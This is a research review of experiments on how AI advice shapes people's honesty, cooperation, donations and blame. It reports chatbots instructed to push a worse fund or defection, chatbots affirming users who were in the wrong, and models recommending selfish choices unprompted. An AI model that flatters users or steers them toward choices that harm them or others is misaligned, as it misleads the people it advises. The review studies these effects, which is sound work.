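In a social dilemma, people rarely get feedback on whether an adviser was right. A player who follows advice to keep their points sees a higher payoff, which seems to confirm the advice, but doesn't see what the others would have contributed in later rounds if the player had cooperated. People may instead judge the adviser by how well it writes code or solves mathematical problems. Its skill at these tasks would make them more likely to follow uncooperative advice only if they also took it as a sign of good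 judgement about sharing. An experiment could test this by showing one group a chatbot succeeding at mathematics and another group the same chatbot failing, then having it recommend defection to both in identical words.

### How readily people follow wrong answers

Recent experiments show that many people follow AI advice without checking it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender". They use the term for adopting the system's judgement as one's own with little scrutiny, as distinct from using a calculator for one step of a problem.

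Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed so that a wrong answer comes easily to mind. Participants could consult a chatbot and did so in more than half of the trials. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than it was without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when participants received both feedback and payment for correct answers.

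Following an adviser that is usually right can be sensible, even if it sometimes leads to mistakes. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) therefore chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask an AI. In the second, the rates were 44% and 3%.

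The other three experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The first number in each cell is the percentage of questions people declined, and the second is the percentage they answered correctly.

| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
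| AI on request, with confidence ratings | 17 / 28 | 21 / 33 | 1 / 10 | 2 / 17 |
| AI on request, with reminders of the stakes | 32 / 28 | 41 / 27 | 2 / 11 | 8 / 16 |
| AI advice shown automatically | 35 / 27 | 39 / 27 | 1 / 7 | 7 / 14 |

Having AI made people lose more money in this task. In the top row, participants with stakes but no AI got 33% of the questions right and 46% wrong, and lost an average of 1.3 cents per question. Those with stakes and AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost an average of 6.4 cents. Yet among participants without stakes, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

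The stakes made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for help less often and gave more correct answers when it was available, though they still rarely declined to answer. Having $0.10 at stake gives a film fan a reason to doubt the AI, but money could have the opposite effect in a social dilemma, where a player advised to keep 100 points has a financial reason to believe the advice.

Participants might also have followed any answer they were given, whether or not it came from an AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test wrong answers from a human, and they leave open whether people trusted the system, took an easy option or responded to its fluency. Participants also had little knowledge to draw on when asked about a turtle in an obscure cartoon. Someone deciding whether to share costs with flatmates knows what they consider fair, even if they know much less than an AI about game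 theory.

When people already have a view of their own, contrary advice may make them less sure of it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a study of 440 people that linked disagreement from an AI to lower confidence, particularly among those who rejected its advice. Shaw and Nave found higher confidence, but their participants could use the chatbot to produce their initial answer. A player who already plans to contribute and hears a case against it is closer to the participants in the 440-person study, and might contribute anyway but feel less certain that it was the right choice.

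Trust in AI seems to make some difference to how much people rely on it, but distrust gives them limited protection from its influence. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, as were people who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed effortful thinking less. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising trust would make people follow more mistakes. In investment experiments by Kappes and colleagues, distrust did not prevent AI from influencing decisions. A news article about the research, Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), reports that finding the advice useful outweighed people's dislike of AI.

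### Whether an argument makes advice more persuasive

The most direct evidence on the effect of arguments comes from two studies of a moral dilemma. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, soon after its release, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed one of these answers to people who were judging a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path.

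The advice changed people's judgements whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. In the version where someone must push a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved when ChatGPT recommended it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. Participants underestimated this influence. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still leaned towards it.

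The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 people who could later identify both their adviser and its recommendation. Those people presumably read the advice more carefully, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller.

All the advice in that study came with an argument, so the argument itself could have persuaded people. In their 2025 paper, Krügel and colleagues tested this by deleting everything from ChatGPT's answers except the recommendation. The table shows the share of participants who then judged it right to push the stranger.

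| Adviser and recommendation | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, don't push | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, don't push | 27% | 23% |

The gap in responses between people given opposite recommendations measures the advice's influence. For ChatGPT, this gap was 43 percentage points when the advice included an argument and 54 when it didn't. The argument thus seems to have reduced the influence by 11 points, but each percentage is based on about 160 people, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 25 points to an increase of about 2, so this kind of argument is unlikely to have made ChatGPT much more influential.

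Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with reasons (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it did not (3.29). Researchers who measured only these ratings could have concluded that reasoning makes AI advice more influential, but participants' judgements showed no such effect.

The arguments came from a chatbot that is now several generations old, and Krügel and colleagues called them well phrased but "not particularly deep". A current model could write better arguments and respond to a user's objections, whereas these participants only read a transcript of someone else's conversation.

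Studies of explanations in other tasks have found mixed results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and in 63.9% when they also saw explanations. They did so in 66.9% of cases when they saw both explanations and separate advice based on each type of data.

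The improvement came mostly from people agreeing with the AI more often, and the extra information did little to help them recognise its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and people become 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong. They gain 7.5 points from following more correct advice and lose 2.5 from following more wrong advice, for a net improvement of 5 points. That is close to the observed increase from 61.8% to 66.9%. If explanations work the same way in a social dilemma, they would increase agreement with a chatbot that recommends defecting as much as with one that recommends contributing.

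In contrast, *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that written analysis from a language model had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Irlenbusch's survey also describes a hiring experiment in which explaining how an algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept its recommendations.

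### What "rational" means in a moral dilemma and a money game

If arguments add little to a recommendation, people may be calling advice rational only after they have followed it, as Krügel and colleagues suggest. This conclusion seems unlikely to carry over from the trolley problem to games for money. Nearly everyone can see that five lives are more than one, so an argument for pushing the stranger adds little information. In the four-player public goods game, some people may not have noticed that keeping 100 points leaves them 50 points better off whatever the others do. They could learn this from an argument but not from a bare recommendation. Researchers could test this by checking beforehand which players understand the payoffs. If an argument affects only those who don't, it works mainly by giving them information.

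Krügel and colleagues also cite evidence that people follow analytical advice, such as advice justified by market research, more readily than intuitive advice. This preference can reverse in matters of taste. The effect of a reasoned case for defecting may therefore depend on how a person sees the decision. For example, a calculation may matter more to someone who treats a shared bill as a financial problem than to someone who treats it as a question of friendship.

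A player in a money game, unlike someone judging the trolley problem, may already want one of the options for its payoff, so a one-line recommendation might be enough to persuade them to take it. A player who wants to contribute might reject even a good argument against contributing because following it would go against their values.

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When researchers instructed a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people choosing correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can lead people to make financial decisions that leave them worse off. It does not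 show how much of the effect came from the chatbot's arguments, because recommending the worse fund without giving any arguments might also have misled many people.

### Visible reasoning steps

None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of showing people a model's reasoning steps. Krügel and colleagues removed the argument from the final answer, which is different from hiding the text a model writes before it answers. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* supported the AI's advice, but they were not a language model's step-by-step reasoning.

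Showing these steps could make an adviser seem careful, since the user can see it compare several options. It could also reveal uncertainty that the final reply leaves out. A user who sees a balanced list of pros and cons, like those Yuan and colleagues found in a model's reasoning about honesty, may decide that the recommendation could have gone either way. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues in which people classified movie reviews with a system's help. Highlighting the system's keywords or showing its confidence could lower people's trust when its logic seemed unintuitive.

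Reasoning steps also make a reply longer and may keep the user waiting, either of which could affect how hard the adviser seems to have worked. A fair test would give everyone the same recommendation and final argument after the same delay. One group would see the steps, another would see only a note that the system had reasoned before answering, and a third would see neither. If the note increased advice-following as much as the steps did, people would be responding to the belief that the system reasons rather than to the reasoning it showed.

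## Whether AI advice makes people less cooperative or less honest

Only a few experiments measure how people treat others after getting advice from an AI system. When researchers made sure the advice was selfish, many people followed it and lied or defected more. Researchers found no clear change in how much people gave when they discussed a donation with an ordinary chatbot. Most of this difference probably comes from what the systems recommended.

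### When the advice is to lie or defect

Leib and colleagues used the die-rolling task to test the effect of advice to lie. They paid 367 people to write short texts encouraging either honesty or lying. They used these texts to train GPT-J, an open language model from 2021 that is far weaker than current chatbots, to write similar advice. After discarding unclear texts, they had 1,817 other people do the task, most after reading one piece of advice. The advised groups in the table knew only that their text was equally likely to come from a person or an AI.

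| Advice | Average report | Share of 6s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
| AI, be honest | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| Human, be honest | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| AI, lie | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| Human, lie | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |

Leib and colleagues describe the change from 3.99 to 4.60 as a 15% increase, but this understates the change in lying, because honest reports would average 3.5. The average report was 0.49 points above that level without advice and more than twice as far above it, 1.10 points, after AI advice to lie. The share of 6s gives a rough idea of how many people told the most profitable lie. If everyone who rolled a 6 reported it, about 5% of people who rolled a lower number falsely reported a 6 when they had no advice, and about 19% did so after AI advice to lie.

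Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, even though people without advice lied enough to leave room for improvement. This fits the idea that people use advice as an excuse, but the evidence is not conclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI advice to be honest includes a drop of up to 0.28 points in the average report, which would be more than half of the lying that occurred without advice.

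GPT-J's results also suggest that an adviser doesn't have to reason well to make people less honest. Participants who guessed whether a person or an AI had written their advice were right 49.9% of the time. People who knew their advice to lie came from an AI reported 4.62 on average, almost the same as those who didn't know. It helped that GPT-J had learned from texts people wrote to persuade, and that the researchers chose which of its texts to use.

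After the task, participants rated how justifiable and how common it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. People who had read advice to lie gave higher ratings on both questions than people who had read advice to be honest. Participants who gave higher ratings also reported higher rolls. How much responsibility they assigned to the adviser did not predict their reports. This suggests that the advice worked more by making lying seem acceptable than by giving people someone to blame.

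However, these ratings explain only part of the effect. When Leib and colleagues included them in their model, along with ratings of how appropriate lying was, the estimated effect of AI advice to lie fell from 0.59 to 0.40 points, about two thirds of its original size. The ratings may also be partly rationalisations, since participants gave them afterwards.

In the die-rolling task, a lie costs the researchers money. *AI Advice and Cooperation* (Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra, 2024) tested selfish advice in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting costs the other player money. The experiment, with 500 people in the United States, is probably the most direct test so far of whether people defect when an AI system recommends it. Both players earned 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 1. Each point was worth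 10p, so defecting earned a player 10p or 20p more than cooperating but cost the other player 40p or 50p.

Most participants had four minutes to chat with GPT-4o before choosing. The researchers had instructed it to promote either cooperation or defection, and they told half of these participants about the instruction. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated, calculated from the published regression coefficients. For example, the coefficient for people without a chatbot is 1.325, which corresponds to 1/(1 + e^−1.325), or 79%.

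| Chatbot | Bias not disclosed | Bias disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes cooperation | 79% | 90% |
| Promotes defection | 54% | 26% |
| No chatbot | 79% | – |

Without disclosure, the selfish chatbot lowered cooperation by 25 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 38. The cooperative chatbot made no difference. But the cooperation rate without a chatbot was unusually high, at 79%. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini had found a rate of 50.6% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. If the 79% was high by chance, the selfish chatbot lowered cooperation by less than it seems, and the cooperative one raised it somewhat. Either way, cooperation was 25 points lower with the selfish chatbot than with the cooperative one.

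The effect on people who received selfish advice was probably larger. About 74% of the participants with a chatbot asked it for advice about the game, and the selfish version recommended defecting to 81% of those who asked, so only about 60% of its users received that recommendation. If the chatbot influenced only those users, it lowered their cooperation by about 42 points (25 ÷ 0.6), and roughly half of those who would have cooperated defected instead. In the more worrying of the two invented scenarios for the four-link argument, only 12% of the people who received selfish advice followed it.

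These participants may have defected because they expected their partners to defect, rather than because the chatbot's argument convinced them. The chatbot told one participant that defecting "typically offers a beneficial outcome regardless of the scenario", which is true of the player's own payoff. But everyone with a chatbot knew that their partner could use the same one, so a player who was given an argument for defecting could suspect that the partner had been given it too. Participants with the selfish chatbot did expect less cooperation from their partners.

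Beliefs about the partner would matter to conditional cooperators but not to purely selfish players. This could explain why disclosure made the selfish chatbot more harmful, because participants who knew about its bias also knew that their partner's chatbot was promoting defection. However, Aharon and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs after they had chosen, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify defecting.

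Someone who asks a chatbot about a cleaning rota has less reason to think their flatmates got the same advice. The effect could be smaller in such cases, unless people come to assume that everyone asks a chatbot and that chatbots usually recommend the selfish option.

### When an ordinary chatbot gives the advice

Chatbots sometimes recommend defecting without being told to promote it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, posed as participants and asked two chatbots for advice on a one-round public goods game with four players. The advice depended heavily on the chatbot. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 runs and everything in 54. These results are much better evidence that chatbots recommend defecting than experiments in which models play for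 themselves, and they are less reassuring than the earlier studies of advice.

ChatGPT also usually advised against cooperating in a game where cooperation can benefit everyone. In the weakest-link game, each of four players divides 20 hours between a private and a group project, and the group project pays according to the fewest hours anyone puts in. If everyone puts in all 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, compared with 20 if nobody puts in any. ChatGPT recommended putting no hours into the group project in 81 of 100 runs, while Gemini recommended all 20 in 95. A player who follows ChatGPT's advice doesn't risk losing out when someone else contributes less, but cannot earn more than 20 coins.

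Atella-Suri and Kube recorded the chatbots' answers but did not test whether people would follow them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier and colleagues had participants make a real decision about how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5, chatted with another participant, or received no advice, with about 140 people in each group.

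| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. For the chatbot and no-advice groups, the factor was 2.37 in favour of no effect, meaning that the data were 2.37 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one. Someone who had thought both equally likely would now put the probability of no effect at about 70%. For human advice compared with none, the factor was 5.92, which gives a probability of about 86% from the same starting point.

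A Bayes factor also depends on the effect sizes the researchers consider likely. Maier and colleagues used a standard setting, which assumes a 50% chance that any effect is larger than about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly £17 in this experiment. The observed difference of £4.60 is much closer to zero than to £17, so the Bayes factor favours no effect. But it is only weak evidence against a fall of £5. The data are about 3.5 times as likely if the true fall is £5 as if it is zero, although choosing £5 after seeing the result overstates the support for it.

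The ordinary confidence interval leads to a similar conclusion. The difference of £4.60 has a standard error of about £2.90, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. A fall of £5 would be a sixth of the average donation without advice, which would matter to a charity if many donors consulted chatbots. The researchers would have needed about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

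The comparison with the no-advice group is also flawed because only people with an adviser named an amount beforehand, which might itself have changed what they gave. The amounts they named accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations. Most people changed their amount only a little. Five changed it by more than £50, two after talking to the chatbot and three after talking to a person, and four of these five gave less than they had first named.

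Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Its average rationality rating was 5.82 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for the humans, a difference of 0.98 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the chatbot user would give the higher rationality rating about three times in four. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.92 standard deviations. The rationality ratings were based on what people had expected of the adviser's judgement, so they may partly reflect what people already thought of AI.

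The chatbot seemed more rational than the human advisers but didn't move donations more, which suggests that seeming rational isn't enough to make an adviser influential. But the experiment doesn't show that people would ignore a trusted chatbot's case for keeping the money, because on the whole the chatbot didn't advise people to be selfish. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, more than the average donation in any group. Human advisers suggested an average of £35.90.

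These suggestions were far below the full £97 that the model gave to charity in all 20 runs when asked directly. ChatGPT's advice to contribute nothing to the public goods game might also become more cooperative if a user says they would like to contribute.

The chatbot affirmed what the user was doing or planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This includes implicit affirmation, such as building on the user's plan. The human advisers challenged the user in only 3% of conversations and the chatbot in none, so most of the difference was between affirming the plan and being neutral about it. The human advisers also wrote an average of only 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525, so they had fewer opportunities to affirm the user's plan.

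AI advice may increase cooperation compared with no advice. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* reports that both human and AI advice made people more prosocial in three games, with human advice having the larger effect. With human advice, the probability of choosing the cooperative option in the stag hunt rose by 14%, contributions to a public goods game rose by 19%, and giving in the dictator game rose by 8%. Consulting a chatbot might therefore make people slightly more cooperative than deciding alone, but less cooperative than asking a friend.

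The AI advice in that experiment consisted of prepared texts that gave conflicting recommendations. The public goods advice included a suggestion to contribute everything and another not to be afraid to defect. It also contained a mistake that favoured cooperation. One passage recommended aiming for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice, and described this as everyone contributing the same amount. But in this two-player game, each token contributed returned only 0.75 tokens to the giver, so for selfish players the only equilibrium is for both to contribute nothing.

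Some participants could choose between human and AI advice. Comparing the two is less reliable for this group because people who prefer human advice may already be more generous. Other participants got advice from a randomly chosen source and had to guess whether it was human. For them, any difference must have come from the text rather than the label.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) provide the clearest evidence that agreement from a chatbot can make people less considerate. They studied whether people were willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour after a conflict, rather than how they played money games. Like contributing to a shared pot, these acts require a person to give something up for someone else's benefit.

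In one experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and imagined being the person who had asked an AI about it. The researchers chose conflicts in which users of the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole thought that person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o did not. Participants then read an AI reply that took either the person's side or the forum's. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to affirm them or not to. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the other replies.

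| Question | Hypothetical conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far the person was in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about those conflicts than the chatbot did. The live conversations are probably the better guide to behaviour outside an experiment. The affirming chatbot in that experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

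Neither experiment had a group without AI, so the results can't show whether affirmation made people worse than they would have been on their own. In the live conversations, willingness to repair the relationship averaged roughly 4.4 with the affirming chatbot and 4.9 with the other one. The affirming chatbot may have made people less willing, the other may have made them more willing, or both may have happened.

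Participants also reported only what they intended to do. Saying you will apologise is easier than apologising, and a person who leaves the conversation feeling in the right may still apologise when they next see their friend. Following up a week later, preferably with the other person as well, would give much better evidence.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison of AI and human advice is less certain than these effects. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In Reddit conflicts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models said 51% of the time that the poster wasn't at fault. But Maier and colleagues point out that most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people expect commenters to be argumentative. A friend might take the user's side nearly as often as a chatbot does.

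### When only other people can use AI

AI could also reduce cooperation among people who never consult it. Atella-Suri and Kube compared two groups of about 80 people in a public goods game, none of whom could use AI. One group knew that nobody else could use it either, while the other knew that some of the other players might. The first group contributed an average of 9.53 out of 20 tokens and the second contributed 7.39, or 22% less. The paper gives the difference as 29% because it uses the lower number as the base.

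The result is fairly uncertain. It was statistically significant in a one-sided test, which can detect only a fall, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4.4 tokens to a negligible rise. The researchers found a similar fall in the weakest-link game, from 12.62 to 10.40 hours. They had predicted a rise because they expected people to think AI would help the others see the benefit of working together.

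Lower expectations of what the others would contribute explain little of the 2.14-token fall in contributions in the public goods game. These expectations fell only from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens, so even if everyone had matched what they expected from the others, this would account for only about half a token of the fall. Players' idea of what the others would consider an appropriate contribution changed more, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. Players may therefore have contributed less because they felt less obliged to.

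People in the second group learned that they could not use AI but others could, and they may also have contributed less because this seemed unfair. The researchers could test this by banning some players from using another aid, such as a calculator. If contributions fell just as much, the effect would have little to do with AI.

Atella-Suri and Kube describe two related experiments with somewhat different results. Dvorak and colleagues found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when an AI made their partner's decisions, but only if they knew the AI was deciding. Being unsure whether they faced a person or an AI did not have this effect. Shen and colleagues gave only one side access to a chatbot in a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, although players without the chatbot saw those who had it as more competitive and less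 warm.

Working with a chatbot might also affect how people treat others afterwards, even if the chatbot gives no advice about them. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*, Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) had 158 people solve a language task with either a human or an AI assistant, then play dictator games and take tests of their automatic attitudes towards others. Those who had worked with the AI were less prosocial, but only if they were women. If half of the participants were women, each group had only about 40 of them, and effects that appear in only one subgroup often fail to replicate. Pisch and colleagues suggest that the women lost trust in the assistant's goodwill, which is almost the opposite of the concern that people trust AI too much.

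### Why the results differ

The experiments on advice differ in several ways at once, which makes them look more contradictory than they are.

| Experiment | AI advice | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues | A text that recommends lying | No advice | Die reports for money | More lying |
| Aharon and colleagues | Live chat promoting defection | No chatbot | Paid prisoner's dilemma | Less cooperation |
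| Maier and colleagues | Live chat, content left to the chatbot | No adviser or a human | Donation from a lottery prize | No clear difference |
| *Chatbot or Humanaut?* | A text with mixed suggestions | No advice or human advice | Three paid games | More prosocial than without advice, less than with human advice |
| Cheng and colleagues | A text or live chat that takes the user's side | AI that does not | Stated intentions | Less willingness to repair conflicts |

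Selfish advice changed behaviour both when people read a text and when they had a conversation, so the format doesn't explain the pattern. Payment doesn't explain it either, because people also made paid decisions in the die-rolling task and the prisoner's dilemma, the two experiments in which the researchers made sure that the advice recommended the selfish option. The effect of that advice is hard to reconcile with the view that people have mostly made up their minds. That view may still describe many ordinary conversations, in which the chatbot stays close to what the user already plans to do.

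Affirmation probably seemed to matter for apologies but not for donations because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that didn't. The advisers in the donation experiment differed much less, because neither the chatbot nor the humans challenged people's plans. A chatbot that argued for donating more might have raised donations, and affirmation would then have looked harmful by comparison.

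Differences in content may also explain why human advice sometimes has a better effect than AI advice. Leib and colleagues had people and GPT-J argue for the same behaviour and found almost no difference between the effects of their advice. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, people and AI systems gave different advice, and human advice made players more prosocial. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) also gave people selfish or prosocial advice from both sources, mainly to study how others punish those who act selfishly. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026), in *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, have registered a comparison in which people divide $10 with someone else.

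The results of the paid experiments may not conflict. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome makes the effects comparable. AI advice to lie raised reported die rolls by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the chatbot that promoted defection lowered cooperation by about 0.5. ChatGPT lowered donations by about 0.2, but the confidence interval extends to a fall of 0.4, so the true effect could be as large as the one on lying.

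All the paid experiments on advice measured decisions made soon after people received it. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same flatmates every week might become a little less cooperative each time. But they would see how the flatmates react, which participants in a single-round game never do, and might stop following the advice as a result.

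## Whether following AI advice excuses a person in their own eyes and in others'

Someone who defects on a chatbot's advice may feel less guilty, be blamed less by others, or both. Researchers have tested the effect on blame fairly directly and found that onlookers punish selfish people somewhat less if they followed selfish advice. It makes little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The evidence on guilt is weaker, because most of it comes from imagined situations or from experiments in which the AI did something other than give advice.

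### How onlookers punish people who followed advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had onlookers pay to punish selfish choices. They first collected selfish and prosocial advice from 51 people and from GPT-4. Another 60 people then received advice from a person, advice from GPT-4, or no advice, and chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offsetting charity.

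The main participants were 633 Americans who evaluated the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent. The evaluators knew what the advice had recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not read it. Each evaluator made ten punishment decisions, one for every combination of advice and choice. The table shows the average number of points they spent.

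| Advice the decision-maker received | Punishing the selfish choice | Punishing the prosocial choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 |
| AI, selfish | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| Human, selfish | 4.35 | 2.24 |
| AI, prosocial | 6.03 | 1.74 |
| Human, prosocial | 6.21 | 1.71 |

The last number comes from the regression results, because the 1.17 printed in the paper seems to be a typing error.

Selfish advice reduced the punishment for a selfish choice by about a fifth, which saved the decision-maker 3.2 points, or 13p. People who ignored prosocial advice received 13% more punishment than people who had no advice.

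Selfish advice from a human and from an AI differed as an excuse by only 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 points either way. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra had expected human advice to be the better excuse, because people may see an AI as less responsible for what it recommends. The result instead supports the view that any advice can serve as an excuse, whoever gives it.

Following the advice was only a partial excuse, since about four fifths of the punishment remained. But that punishment was too mild to cancel the gain from selfishness. After the average deductions, a selfish decision-maker ended up ahead of a prosocial one by 30 points with no advice, 34 after selfish advice and 27 after prosocial advice.

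Following the advice reduced punishment by 1.78 points for selfish choices, but by only 0.50 for prosocial ones. Evaluators may have approved of following advice in general, since they also punished prosocial people slightly more for ignoring selfish advice, but that can't fully explain the larger reduction for selfish choices.

The effect could be smaller outside the laboratory. Evaluators answered questions about the advice before each decision, so they were unlikely to overlook it. The decision-makers also hadn't asked for advice, and flatmates may be less forgiving of someone who asked an AI for a reason not to clean. The effect could also be larger if the AI argues its case, since a good argument might be a better excuse than a bare recommendation. The experiment didn't test this because the evaluators never saw an argument.

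Onlookers may accept advice as an excuse even if they know that the adviser wanted to please. In the experiments in *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, human advisers had an incentive to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear, and everyone knew this. Advice to be selfish still substantially reduced the punishment of selfish decision-makers. This may be partly because the advice made the selfish act seem more necessary, although follow-up experiments showed that this wasn't the only reason. If people treat chatbots the same way, a chatbot's advice would still work as an excuse among people who know that chatbots tend to agree with their users.

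### How much of the blame moves to the AI

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra also asked evaluators to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. When the decision-maker had acted selfishly despite prosocial advice, it was about 16 for both. On average, evaluators therefore held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases, and slightly more so when the selfish advice had come from an AI.

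The source of selfish advice thus affected responsibility but not punishment. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra suggest several reasons, including that evaluators didn't want to pay for more punishment or that the difference in responsibility was too small to matter. The second seems sufficient. Selfish people who had followed selfish human advice scored 21.9 points higher on the responsibility scale than those who had ignored prosocial human advice, and evaluators spent 1.86 fewer points punishing them. At that rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by only about 0.17 points, which is within the confidence interval. The responsibility analysis was also exploratory, so the difference between AI and human advisers may not replicate.

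Other studies confirm that people hold AI advisers partly responsible. Hanson, Starr and colleagues asked 555 people to judge robots and humans who gave moral advice. Participants blamed the advisers about as much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared two kinds of car warning system. People divided responsibility between the driver and the system when it was AI-powered, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they considered both systems mere tools.

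An earlier experiment suggests that a machine may be a better excuse than a person when something goes wrong. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) had 149 people in Germany solve logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was a person for some and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as people did. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4.

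After a wrong answer, deciders who had relied on the algorithm received an average reward of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had used their own answers. When the alternative was a person instead of an algorithm, the rewards were nearly equal, at €0.83 and €0.73. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to a person. However, they tested each difference separately and did not test whether one was larger than the other. By a rough calculation from their results, the extra benefit of using a machine was €0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −€0.18 to €0.87, so it could easily be due to chance. The bad outcome was also an honest mistake, which people may excuse more readily than a selfish choice.

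People also blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, used scenarios based on real incidents, such as an AI that put high-status people first in line for vaccines. In the first study, 180 people divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI only 7.8% on average. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had assigned it, on average, 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less.

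Two further studies by Joo varied how the AI was presented. In one, describing it as a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions raised its share of responsibility from 5.8% to 10.2%, while the company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. The evidence is weak because the study had only 101 participants and the results barely reached significance in one-sided tests. The shares also had to total 100%, so assigning more to the AI necessarily left less for the others.

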